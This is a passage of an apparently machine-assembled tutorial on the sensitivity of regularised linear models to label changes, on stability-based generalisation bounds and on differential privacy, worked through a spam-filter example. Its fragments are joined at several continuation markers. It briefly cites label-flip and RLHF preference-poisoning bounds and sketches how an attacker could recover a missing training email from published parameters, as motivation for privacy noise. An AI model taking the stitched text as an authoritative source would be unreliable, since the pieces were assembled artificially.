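The sum on the right contains no labels. Patrini and colleagues call $\mu$ the mean operator and prove that it holds all the information about the labels that a linear model can use under such a loss. For the spam filter, $\mu$ reduces 10,000 labels to 50 numbers, and two sets of labels with the same $\mu$ produce the same filter. For example, if two emails have identical inputs and opposite labels, swapping their labels leaves $\mu$ and the filter unchanged.

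The identity also gives a sharper bound for several flips. Changing $\mu$ to $\mu'$ shifts the gradient of the objective by $-\frac12(\mu'-\mu)$ everywhere, so the model moves by at most $\|\mu'-\mu\|/(2\lambda)$. Anyone with both sets of labels can calculate this bound before training. Flipping the labels of 100 spam emails that share one unit-norm input gives a bound of 10, which is 100 times the one-flip bound. Flipping the labels of 50 spam and 50 legitimate emails with that same input gives a bound of zero, because the changes cancel.

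*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that swapping the two answers in a language-model preference comparison also shifts the gradient by a constant vector if the model is log-linear.

No such identity holds when the input changes and the label stays the same. *Ball Differential Privacy* (Margaryan and Gupta, 2026) studies that case with the same objective as here. For logistic loss without an intercept and with inputs of norm at most 1, it limits the gradient change to $(1 + \|w\|/4)\,\|x - x'\|$. This limit depends on the model because moving the input changes the score, which changes the slope of the loss. The filter's parameter vector has norm at most about 37, so the limit can reach $10.3\,\|x-x'\|$. Under this limit, moving an input by 0.1 can change the gradient as much as flipping its label.

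### More than two classes

A linear model with $K$ classes has one weight vector per class, and these vectors are the rows of a matrix $W$. The softmax function turns the $K$ scores into a vector $p$ of probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$. Margaryan and Gupta derive the gradient with respect to $W$ as $(p - e_y)\,x^\top$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Its norm is $\|p - e_y\|\,\|x\|$.

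Changing the label from $y$ to $y'$ changes the example's gradient by $(e_y - e_{y'})\,x^\top$. Because $p$ cancels, this change has norm $\sqrt2\,\|x\|$ for any model. The row for the old class changes by $x$, the row for the new class changes by $-x$, and the other rows stay the same. With the running example's $n$ and $\lambda$ and an input of norm 1, the trained model moves by at most 0.141.

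The constant in the bound is $\sqrt2$ for a two-class softmax model and 1 for logistic regression, but the two results agree. With two classes, only the difference $v = w_1 - w_2$ affects predictions, and the penalty is smallest when $w_1 = v/2$ and $w_2 = -v/2$. The penalty is then $\frac{\lambda}{4}\|v\|^2$, so the model is logistic regression with strength $\lambda/2$, and $v$ moves by at most $2\|x\|/(\lambda n)$. The stacked pair $(v/2, -v/2)$ has norm $\|v\|/\sqrt2$, so it moves by at most $\sqrt2\,\|x\|/(\lambda n)$.

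Published bounds for replacing a whole example under softmax loss differ in whether they grow with the number of classes $K$. *FedAUXfdp* (2022), a paper on private training across several devices, proves a sensitivity of at most $2\sqrt{K}/(\lambda n)$, while *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data* (2016) gets a bound that does not depend on $K$. The bound need not grow with $K$, because Margaryan and Gupta show that $\|p - e_y\| \le \sqrt2$ for any number of classes. Inputs of norm at most 1 therefore give $L = \sqrt2$ and a replacement bound of $2\sqrt2/(\lambda n)$. With ten classes and $\lambda n = 10$, this bound is 0.28, compared with 0.63 from *FedAUXfdp*. The bound for changing only the label is half as large, at 0.14.

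The direction of the change is also useful, because once an example's input is known, its gradient can take only $K$ values, one for each label. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2021) protects labels and treats inputs as public, and one of its algorithms adds noise only in the $K$-dimensional subspace that contains those gradients. With 10 classes and 50 features, this subspace has 10 dimensions out of 500.

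### Losses where the shift depends on the model

Under hinge loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is $-1$ for the label $+1$ when the score is below 1, and zero when the score is above 1. For the label $-1$, the slope is $+1$ when the score is above $-1$, and zero when the score is below $-1$. Flipping a label therefore changes the gradient by $2\|x\|$ if the score is between $-1$ and $1$, and by $\|x\|$ if it is outside that range. The largest change is $2L$, so knowing that only labels change doesn't improve the worst-case constant.

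The gradient of the squared loss $\frac12(w\cdot x - y)^2$ with respect to $w$ is $(w\cdot x - y)\,x$. Changing the label from $y$ to $y'$ changes this gradient by $(y - y')\,x$, which has norm $|y'-y|\,\|x\|$. The term containing $w$ cancels, so the change is the same for every $w$, even though the gradient itself is unbounded in $w$.

Replacing a whole example leaves a difference that still depends on $w$. For inputs of norm at most 1 and labels between $-1$ and $1$, *Revisiting differentially private linear regression* (2018) gives the gradient bound $L = \|w\|_{\max} + 1$ for this case, where $\|w\|_{\max}$ is the largest allowed parameter norm. *Accuracy First* shows that $\|w_S\| \le 1/\sqrt\lambda$ for ridge regression, using the same comparison of objective values that limited the logistic filter's norm. *Personalized Differential Privacy for Ridge Regression* (2024) also uses a limit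 on the norm in its replacement bound.

Suppose the spam filter predicts a rating between $-1$ and $1$ and trains with squared loss at the same $n$ and $\lambda$. Then $\|w_S\| \le 31.6$, $L = 32.6$ and the bound for replacing an example is 6.5. Changing one rating from one end of the scale to the other moves the model by at most 0.2.

Another way to get a finite $L$ is to change the loss. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) uses the Huber loss, which equals squared loss for errors up to a threshold $C$ and is linear beyond it. Its slope is at most $C$ in absolute value, so inputs of norm at most $R$ give $L = CR$. A label change then shifts the gradient by at most $\min\{|y'-y|,\,2C\}\,\|x\|$. If both the old and the new label lie more than $C$ above the prediction, the shift is zero. However, a label change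 no longer adds a purely linear term to the objective.

For some losses, no finite constant bounds how much a label change can alter the gradient. Under the squared hinge loss, $\max\{0,\,1-ys\}^2$, a flip changes the gradient by $2(1+|s|)\,\|x\|$ once $|s|$ exceeds 1, so the change grows with the size of the score. Margaryan and Gupta bound the minimiser's norm by $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$ for this loss. In the running example, that norm is at most 44.7, and a flip can move the model by at most about 9.1.

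In the table, $R$ is the largest input norm and the labels are $\pm1$ except under softmax, squared and Huber loss.

| Loss | Gradient change from one label change | Generic $2L$ | Adds only a linear term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\|x\|$ | $2R$ | yes |
| Softmax cross-entropy | $\sqrt2\,\|x\|$ | $2\sqrt2\,R$ | yes |
| Squared, $\frac12(s-y)^2$ | $\lvert y'-y\rvert\,\|x\|$ | none | yes |
| Linear | $2\|x\|$ | $2R$ | yes |
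| Hinge | $\|x\|$ or $2\|x\|$ | $2R$ | no |
| Huber, threshold $C$ | at most $\min\{\lvert y'-y\rvert, 2C\}\,\|x\|$ | $2CR$ | no |
| Squared hinge | $4\|x\|$ if $\lvert s\rvert\le1$, else $2(1+\lvert s\rvert)\,\|x\|$ | none | no |

### Ridge regression solved exactly

With squared loss and an L2 penalty, the movement has an exact formula. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ inputs, and $y$ the vector of labels. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

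$$\frac1n X^\top(Xw - y) + \lambda w = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_S = (X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

The labels appear only at the far right. If they change to $y'$ and the inputs stay the same, then

$$w_{S'} - w_S = (X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top (y' - y).$$

In ridge regression, doubling every label change doubles the model's movement, and the movement from changing two labels is the sum of the movements from changing each alone, but neither is true of logistic regression.

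The score for any new input $x$ is also linear in the labels. It equals $\alpha\cdot y$ with $\alpha = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}x$, so raising the $i$th label by 1 adds $\alpha_i$ to the score. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, use this form because $\alpha$ doesn't depend on the labels. They can compute it once and then work out how the score behaves under many sets of labels without retraining. Their classes are 0 and 1, so flipping the $i$th label either adds $\alpha_i$ to the score or subtracts it.

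When a single label shifts by 1, the gradient proof bounds the movement by $1/(n\lambda) = 0.1$. The largest possible movement is $1/(1 + n\lambda) = 0.091$, which occurs when the changed example's input has norm 1 and is perpendicular to all the other inputs. The extra 1 in the denominator is the curvature that the changed example contributes.

### A bound that grows with the square root

The gradient proof adds up the worst case for every changed label, so its bound grows in proportion to the number of changed labels, $k$. The exact formula gives a bound that grows only as $\sqrt{k}$.

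A singular value decomposition splits $X$ into separate channels. Each channel connects one pattern of labels with one direction in parameter space, and its strength is a singular value $\tau \ge 0$. The matrix $(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$ takes the part of $y'-y$ that follows the label pattern, multiplies it by $\tau/(\tau^2 + n\lambda)$, and moves the model by that amount along the matching direction. Since $(\tau - \sqrt{n\lambda})^2 \ge 0$, the denominator is at least $2\tau\sqrt{n\lambda}$, and the multiplier never exceeds $1/(2\sqrt{n\lambda})$. Therefore

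$$\|w_{S'} - w_S\| \le \frac{\|y'-y\|}{2\sqrt{n\lambda}}.$$

This inequality is standard in inverse problems, where $y$ holds noisy measurements and $w$ is the unknown object behind them. *A Finite Data Based Regularization in a Normed Linear Space Setting* (2026) uses it to bound the effect of noisy data. Behrens, Iske and colleagues (2026), in *A remark on an error analysis for classical and learned Tikhonov regularization*, derive it from the singular values and note that it is sharp only if some singular value $\tau$ attains the maximum, at $\tau = \sqrt{n\lambda}$.

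If $k$ labels each shift by 1, then $\|y'-y\| = \sqrt{k}$. For $n = 10{,}000$, $\lambda = 0.001$ and inputs of norm at most 1, the bounds are:

| Labels changed | Linear bound, $k/(n\lambda)$ | Square-root bound, $\sqrt{k}/(2\sqrt{n\lambda})$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 16 |

The two bounds are equal at $k = n\lambda/4$, which is 2.5 here, so the linear bound is tighter only when one or two labels change.

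The multiplier is small for very strong and very weak channels, and largest for channels that are weak but not negligible. Suppose each email has a single feature with the same value $a$ and every label rises by 1. The weight then rises by $na/(na^2 + n\lambda) = a/(a^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the rise is about 1.0 for both $a = 1$ and $a = 0.001$, but 15.8 for $a = \sqrt{\lambda} \approx 0.0316$, which reaches the square-root bound. A strong feature needs only a small weight to fit the new labels, and the penalty keeps the weight on a very weak feature small.

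The earlier bound for several labels that uses the largest singular value also grows with $\sqrt{k}$, but it is looser for ridge regression. With inputs of norm 1 spread evenly over 50 dimensions, it gives $1.41\sqrt{k}$, while the ridge bound gives $0.16\sqrt{k}$. The earlier bound is looser because it multiplies by the largest $\tau$ and divides only by the penalty's curvature. In ridge regression, inputs that make $\tau$ large along a direction also add curvature along it.

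The square-root bound also limits the length of the trained vector. If all labels are zero, the minimum is at $w = 0$, so $\|w_S\|$ is the distance the minimum moves when the labels change from zero to their real values. For ratings between $-1$ and $1$, this distance is at most $1/(2\sqrt\lambda) = 15.8$, half the limit from comparing objective values. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017) uses this bound with the summed form of the penalty. Using this smaller limit lowers the bound for replacing a whole example from 6.5 to 3.4.

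Behrens and colleagues use the same inequality to choose the penalty. Suppose that the correct labels equal $Xw^\dagger$ for some true vector $w^\dagger = X^\top z$ with $\|z\| \le \rho$, and that the labels in hand differ from them by at most $\delta$ in norm. Then the distance from the trained model to $w^\dagger$ is at most

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{n\lambda}} + \rho\sqrt{n\lambda}\right).$$

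The effect of the wrong labels (the first term) shrinks as the penalty grows, while the bias that the penalty introduces (the second term) increases. Their sum is smallest at $n\lambda = \delta/\rho$. Overestimating or underestimating $\delta$ by a factor of four raises this bound by only 25%.

The square-root bound does not carry over to the logistic spam filter. Its derivation assumes that the Hessian is the same at every $w$ and counts each input at full weight. Under logistic loss, an email adds $p(1-p)\,xx^\top/n$ to the Hessian. Since $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but 0.0099 when $p = 0.99$, confident predictions remove most of the curvature that keeps the multiplier small.

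## Stability and generalisation: what a bound on movement implies for test error

People who use the spam filter care about its loss on email that arrives after training. This loss is usually higher than the loss on the training emails, because training picks parameters that suit those emails. The difference is called the generalisation gap. If replacing any one training email barely moves the parameters, then the filter's loss on that email would be almost as low without training on it, and this limits the gap.

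### From movement to loss

Multiplying the bound on movement by $L$ limits the change in loss when one training example is replaced. For every example $z$, seen or unseen,

$$|\ell(w_S; z) - \ell(w_{S'}; z)| \le L\cdot\frac{2L}{\lambda n} = \frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

A learning algorithm is $\gamma$-uniformly stable if replacing any one example, in any training set, changes the loss at any test point by at most $\gamma$. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced this analysis and applied it to regularised methods such as support vector machines. ERM with an L2 penalty has $\gamma = 2L^2/(\lambda n)$, which is 0.2 for the spam filter. For comparison, a filter that scores every email 0 has a loss of 0.69. If only a label changes, the logistic filter moves half as far in the worst case, and the loss at any test point changes by at most 0.1.

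### The swapping proof

Let $R(w)$ be the expected loss of $w$ on a new example and $R_S(w)$ the average loss on the training set. Assume that the $n$ training examples and one extra example $z'$ are independent draws from the same distribution. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with $z_i$ replaced by $z'$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(w_S; z') = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(w_{S^{(i)}}; z_i).$$

On the left, $z_i$ is in the training set and $z'$ is the test example. On the right they have traded places, and since both come from the same distribution, trading places cannot change an average. The left side is the expected test loss, so averaging over $i$ and subtracting the expected training loss gives

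$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(w_S) - R_S(w_S)\big] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w_{S^{(i)}}; z_i) - \ell(w_S; z_i)\big] \le \frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

Each term on the right compares the loss on $z_i$ of two models, one trained without $z_i$ and one trained with it. The two training sets differ in one example, so uniform stability bounds every term.

For the linear loss with inputs of norm 1, the expected gap is exactly $(1-\|m\|^2)/(\lambda n)$, where $m$ is the expected value of $yx$. If the labels are coin flips, $m = 0$ and the gap is $1/(\lambda n)$, half of the bound.

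The number of features does not appear in the bound. The main alternative, uniform convergence, bounds the difference between training and test loss for all parameter vectors at once. Attia and Koren (2022) note in *Uniform Stability for First-Order Empirical Risk Minimization* that for general convex losses this difference can be as large as order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is useless once there are more parameters than examples.

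These results concern the logistic loss, but users mostly notice misclassified emails. The proof does not apply directly to the error rate, because a tiny movement of the model can flip the sign of a score close to zero. However, every misclassified email has a logistic loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the error rate is at most the average loss divided by 0.69. If the expected training loss is 0.1, the expected test loss is at most 0.3, so the expected error rate is at most 43%, which is a weak guarantee for a spam filter.

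### Choosing λ for test loss

A large $\lambda$ makes the gap small but holds the model near the origin, where it may fit badly. The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David calls this the fitting-stability trade-off. To put numbers on it, let $w^*$ be the vector with the lowest expected loss and $B$ its norm. Since $w_S$ minimises the penalised objective and the penalty is never negative,

$$R_S(w_S) \le F_S(w_S) \le F_S(w^*) = R_S(w^*) + \frac{\lambda}{2}B^2.$$

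The vector $w^*$ does not depend on the training set, so the expected value of $R_S(w^*)$ is $R(w^*)$. Adding the bound on the gap gives a limit on the excess risk, which is how much worse the trained model is than the best one:

$$\mathbb{E}\,R(w_S) - R(w^*) \le \frac{2L^2}{\lambda n} + \frac{\lambda}{2}B^2.$$

The same argument works for any fixed comparison vector, so it still applies when no best vector exists. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) proves a bias bound of the same form, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|f_0\|^2$, for a penalty on the model's average squared output instead of on its parameters.

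Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2L}{B\sqrt n}, \qquad \text{excess risk} \le \frac{2LB}{\sqrt n}.$$

The two terms are equal at this $\lambda$, which is 0.002 for $n = 10{,}000$, $L = 1$ and $B = 10$. Their sum is then 0.2.

| $\lambda$ | Stability term, $2L^2/(\lambda n)$ | Bias term, $\lambda B^2/2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
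| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The running example's $\lambda$ of 0.001 is half the value that minimises the bound, yet the bound is only 25% above its minimum. This tolerance is useful because the best $\lambda$ depends on $B$, which nobody knows in advance. But a $\lambda$ ten times too large or too small gives a bound of 1.01, which is worse than the loss of 0.69 that a filter gets by ignoring its input. Halving the minimum bound requires four times as many emails.

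*All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* credits Bousquet and Elisseeff with observing that $\lambda$ of order $1/\sqrt n$ gives excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$. In 2009, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan showed that the penalty can be necessary by constructing a convex problem, with a number of parameters exponential in $n$, in which plain ERM fails but regularised ERM succeeds. They also proved that if the loss itself is $\lambda$-strongly convex, the expected excess risk is of order $L^2/(\lambda n)$, with no bias term because no penalty is added.

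Attia and Koren use the same trade-off to make fast optimisers stable. Their procedure runs an optimiser on the training loss plus an L2 penalty until it is very close to the penalised minimum, then halves the penalty and continues from there. Each stage ends near a stable point, and successive stages approach the unpenalised minimum. With Nesterov's accelerated gradient method as the optimiser, the training loss after $T$ steps is within order $1/T^2$ of its minimum, up to logarithmic factors, and the procedure is uniformly stable with $\gamma$ of order $T^2/n$.

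### Guarantees for a single training set

A bound on the average over all possible training sets does not rule out a bad result on the one training set an engineer has. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $M$, and we want a guarantee that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Replacing one example changes the test loss by at most $\gamma$ and the training loss by at most $\gamma + M/n$, so the gap between them changes by at most $2\gamma + M/n$. McDiarmid's inequality says that a function of $n$ independent variables, each of which can change it by at most $c$, exceeds its mean by more than $c\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)/2}$ with probability at most $\delta$. Bousquet and Elisseeff's argument applies this inequality to the gap, which multiplies $\gamma$ by $\sqrt n$. When $\gamma$ is about $1/\sqrt n$, as it is at the best $\lambda$, the guarantee does not improve with more data.

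Most later work has aimed to remove that $\sqrt n$. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, replaced $\gamma\sqrt n$ with $\sqrt{\gamma M}$ and proved that the mean squared gap is of order $\gamma^2 + M^2/n$, which suggested that the bound should scale with $\gamma$ itself. In 2019 they proved this scaling up to logarithms. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, reduced the logarithms to a single factor of $\log n$ and asked whether it could also be removed. In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed it in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*.

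The table gives the stability part of each bound with all constant factors set to 1, for $\gamma = 0.01$, $M = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$. This $\gamma$ corresponds to $\lambda = 0.02$ in the running example.

| Year | Stability term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $\gamma\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)}$ | 2.1 |
| 2018 | $\sqrt{\gamma M\log(1/\delta)}$ | 0.21 |
| 2019, Feldman and Vondrak | $\gamma\log n\,\log(n/\delta)$ | 1.3 |
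| 2019, Bousquet and colleagues | $\gamma\log n\,\log(1/\delta)$ | 0.42 |
| 2026 | $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$ | 0.046 |

At this sample size the 2018 form gives a tighter bound than both forms from 2019, which become tighter only at larger $n$. Every bound also has a sampling term, $M\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, which is 0.02 here. This term reflects chance in which examples are drawn, and it would remain even if the algorithm returned the same model for every training set.

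The August theorem concerns sums of weakly interacting functions. Let $Z_1,\ldots,Z_n$ be independent and let each $g_i$ be a function of all of them. Suppose that $g_i$ averages to zero over $Z_i$ when the others are fixed, that its average given $Z_i$ alone is at most $M$ in absolute value, and that changing any other $Z_j$ changes it by at most $\beta$. Then for every $p \ge 2$,

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\Big\|_p \le 16pn\beta + M\sqrt{2pn}, \qquad \|X\|_p = \big(\mathbb{E}|X|^p\big)^{1/p}.$$

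For a learning algorithm, consider a model trained with a fresh example in place of $Z_i$. The function $g_i$ is this model's test loss minus its loss on $Z_i$, averaged over the fresh example. The sum of these functions is within $2n\gamma$ of $n$ times the gap, and $\beta = 2\gamma$. The theorem therefore bounds the $p$-norm of the gap by $33p\gamma + M\sqrt{2p/n}$, and taking $p$ close to $\log(1/\delta)$ gives the bound in the last row of the table.

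The proof splits each $g_i$ into its average given $Z_i$ and a remainder. The averages are independent, so they contribute only the ordinary sampling term. Bousquet and colleagues controlled the remainders by grouping the examples into blocks at about $\log n$ scales and adding up the errors, which produced the $\log n$ factor in their bound. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen treat all the examples at once, first for random signs and then for general data.

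Another 2026 paper by the same two authors, *Algorithmic Stability I*, proves a similar result for functions whose values are vectors in a Hilbert space (a space with an inner product, possibly of infinite dimension). Its main theorem takes remainders $h_i$ that average to zero both given $Z_i$ alone and given all the other variables. If changing $Z_j$ changes $h_i$ by at most $\gamma_{ij}$ in norm, then for every $p \ge 2$,

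$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n h_i\Big\|_p \le 15p\,\Big(\sum_{i\ne j}\gamma_{ij}^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The norm of the sum takes the place of the absolute value on the left. Because each pair has its own sensitivity, a few influential examples no longer set the bound for all the others. Vector values let the theorem cover gradients as well as losses. It also yields a bound on the gap with explicit constants. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

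$$84\gamma\log\frac{e^2}{\delta} + 2\sqrt{\frac{V\log(e^2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{4M\log(e^2/\delta)}{n},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the trained model's loss on new examples.

These constants are far too large to give a useful bound in the running example. At $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.2$ the first term is 84, and at $\lambda = 0.001$ it takes about 8.4 million emails to bring that term down to 0.1. The theorems show how the guarantee scales with $n$ and $\delta$, but an engineer with 10,000 emails learns more from holding some of them back as a test set.

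### How much of the tail is real

Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed uniformly stable algorithms whose gap is of order $\gamma + M/\sqrt n$ with constant probability. That left open whether the gap really grows with $\log(1/\delta)$ when one asks for higher confidence. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, proved that it does. For every sufficiently large $n$ and every $\gamma$ between 0 and $M$, there is one learning problem and one $\gamma$-uniformly stable algorithm, with losses in $[0, M]$, such that

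$$\Pr\Big(R(A_S) - R_S(A_S) \ge c_1\min\big\{M,\ \gamma p + M\sqrt{p/n}\big\}\Big) \ge e^{-p}$$

for every $p$ from 1 to $c_0n$, where $A_S$ is the trained model and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. Setting $p = \log(1/\delta)$ recovers the August upper bound, so the two match up to constants. *Algorithmic Stability I* contains a similar lower bound with a different construction.

Dewasurendra's algorithm is artificial. It has exponentially many random features and reacts only when one of them happens to lean strongly one way in the training set. The labels are all zero. The theorem shows that no proof can rule out such a heavy tail using $\gamma$ and $M$ alone, but it does not show that L2-regularised ERM has one. A better guarantee has to use another property of the algorithm.

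For strongly convex losses, the extra ingredient is curvature. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy compare the trained model with the best one on the same examples, so most of the luck in the draw cancels. If every loss is $\lambda$-strongly convex and $L$-Lipschitz, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big(\ell(w;z) - \ell(w^*;z)\big)^2 \le L^2\|w - w^*\|^2 \le \frac{2L^2}{\lambda}\big(R(w) - R(w^*)\big).$$

The noise in the comparison therefore shrinks as $w$ approaches $w^*$. They obtained excess risk of order $L^2\log n\,\log(1/\delta)/(\lambda n)$ with high probability, which answered a question from the 2009 paper up to the factor of $\log n$. *Algorithmic Stability I* removes that factor, with a constant of 1,310.

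For the spam filter, this result applies to the penalised loss, because the penalty makes that loss strongly convex. A bound on the unpenalised loss still includes the bias term, so an engineer who cares about that loss still has a reason to let $\lambda$ shrink, despite the faster rate in $n$.

### What goes wrong when λ is very small

The excess-risk bound of order $1/(\lambda n)$ for strongly convex losses becomes vacuous once $\lambda$ falls to about $1/n$. A vacuous bound does not show that the model is bad, so it is natural to ask whether ERM actually fails there. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* gives part of the answer. In addition to the case of $\lambda$ near $n^{-3/2}$, where the excess risk does not shrink at all, the paper proves a bound for every $\lambda$ between $n^{-3/2}$ and $n^{-1/2}$. For each such $\lambda$ there is a problem with $6n$ parameters,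 1-Lipschitz losses and strong convexity $\lambda$ in which, with probability at least one half, the excess risk is at least of order

$$\frac{1}{\lambda n^{3/2}}.$$

The construction uses the training set to move the model in a direction that raises the test loss. There are $2n$ possible examples, so a sample of $n$ misses at least half of them. A linear term in the loss makes one block of parameters record which examples are in the sample. An error-correcting code (a set of sign patterns that all differ in many places) assigns each possible record its own direction in a second block. A further convex term pulls the second block in the assigned direction, along which the loss stays flat on every example in the sample and rises on every example outside it. This pull has strength of order $n^{-3/2}$ and only the curvature $\lambda$ opposes it, so the second block moves a distance of order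 $1/(\lambda n^{3/2})$ and the test loss rises in proportion.

Any $\lambda$-strongly convex loss is a convex loss plus an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$, so the result covers regularised ERM. A positive $\lambda$ is therefore not enough by itself to guarantee a small excess risk. With $n = 10{,}000$ and constants ignored, the worst-case excess risk is of order 1 at $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ and between 0.01 and 1 at $\lambda = 0.0001$. Whether it is closer to 0.01 or 1 in the second case is an open problem. That case is relevant in practice, since scikit-learn's default setting gives $\lambda = 0.0001$ at this $n$. For $\lambda$ above $1/\sqrt n$, the paper says that the upper bound of $1/(\lambda n)$ has the right order.

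These are worst cases over all convex problems, and the harmful one was constructed deliberately. The 50 features of an ordinary spam filter trained on 10,000 emails are too few to hold such a code.

### True labels and random labels

*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) raises a different objection to uniform stability. Standard neural networks trained on an image dataset with random labels fitted those labels almost perfectly, although their accuracy on new images could be no better than chance. The same networks generalise well when trained on the true labels. Uniform stability is a maximum over all training sets, including every possible labelling, so it has the same value in both cases and cannot explain why the networks generalise in only one of them.

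The premise also holds for the spam filter, since $\gamma$ is 0.2 whether the labels are real or coin flips. But the objection matters little for a model this stable, because we can tell the two cases apart from the training loss. No filter can have an expected logistic loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on new emails with coin-flip labels. The expected gap between test and training loss is at most 0.2, so the expected training loss on coin-flip labels is at least 0.49, which means the filter cannot memorise them.

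I think the objection is strongest when the argument is reversed. An algorithm that drives its logistic training loss to zero on coin-flip labels must have $\gamma \ge 0.69$. Its stability bound is therefore vacuous on the true labels too, no matter how well the algorithm does on them. For the running example, the bound no longer rules out memorisation when $\lambda$ is below about 0.0003, even though a linear filter with 50 features cannot memorise 10,000 random labels at any $\lambda$.

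One response is to replace the maximum with an average. On-average stability is the expected change in the loss on $z_i$ when a fresh example replaces $z_i in training. By the swapping identity, this equals the expected gap between test and training error, so it depends on the labels. It is hard to bound without falling back on the worst case. Attia and Koren list Maurer (2017) and Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018) among those who have derived data-dependent bounds from stability.

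For L2-regularised ERM, a data-dependent bound follows from the steps already used. Convexity limits the change in loss on $z_i$ to the gradient norm there times the distance moved, and the gradient proof bounds that distance using the actual gradients instead of $L$. Let $g_{\text{test}}$ be the norm of the trained model's loss gradient on a new example and $g_{\text{train}}$ the norm on a training example. Then

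$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(w_S) - R_S(w_S)\big] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[g_{\text{test}}\,(g_{\text{test}} + g_{\text{train}})\big]}{\lambda n}.$$

Replacing both norms by $L$ recovers $2L^2/(\lambda n)$. Under logistic loss with inputs of norm 1, the gradient norm is the probability that the filter assigns to the wrong label. If that probability is 0.05 for every email, the bound is 0.0005. If the labels are random and the predictions are near 0.5, the bound is about 0.05, a hundred times larger.

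This bound does distinguish true labels from random ones, but it contains $g_{\text{test}}$, which depends on the model's performance on new data. Estimating $g_{\text{test}}$ requires held-out emails, which could be used to measure the test loss directly. So the bound explains why a filter that predicts well also has a small gap, but it doesn't guarantee in advance that a given filter will predict well.

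Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy avoid the circularity by using the training loss, which the engineer can measure. Their bound on the test loss is slightly more than the training loss, plus a term of order $(\gamma\log n + M/n)\log(1/\delta)$. When the training loss is near zero, the usual $1/\sqrt n$ sampling term disappears. The $\gamma$ in the remaining term is still the worst case over all labellings, so the bound doesn't help with a model that can fit any labels it is given.

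## Differential privacy: adding noise in proportion to the bound

A privacy guarantee has to hold for every training set, however unlikely, so the worst case over all training sets is the right quantity here, although it gives little information about how well one particular filter will generalise.

Suppose a company publishes the spam filter's 50 parameters, and an attacker already has 9,999 of the 10,000 training emails. At the minimum, the loss gradients of all 10,000 emails sum to $-n\lambda w_S$. The attacker can compute 9,999 of these gradients and subtract them from the total, which leaves the gradient of the missing email's loss, a multiple of its feature vector. Regularisation alone doesn't prevent this attack, but adding random noise does, and the bound on the model's movement determines how much noise is enough.

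### What differential privacy guarantees

A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring training sets $S$ and $S'$ and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in E] + \delta.$$

Two training sets are neighbours here if they differ by the replacement of one example. Ordinary training does not satisfy differential privacy with $\delta = 0$ for any $\varepsilon$. It always returns $w_S$ on $S$ and a different vector on $S'$, so the probability of returning $w_S$ is 1 on $S$ and 0 on $S'$.

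Suppose the attacker considers two candidates for the missing email equally likely. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the published model can raise their confidence in one candidate from 50% to at most 73%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is 52.5%, and with $\varepsilon = 8$ it is 99.97%. The guarantee is weaker for people who contribute more data, because applying the definition $k$ times gives a parameter of $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ emails from one sender.

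The parameter $\delta$ allows for rare failures. It has to be well below $1/n$, because an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen email in full satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$.

### Noise on the trained parameters

Output perturbation means training normally and then adding noise to the parameters. Chaudhuri and colleagues took the idea from earlier work by Dwork and others on releasing statistics. Their conditions are those of the movement bound with $L = 1$, so the sensitivity is at most $2/(\lambda n)$. The algorithm trains $w_S$, draws a vector $b$ with density proportional to

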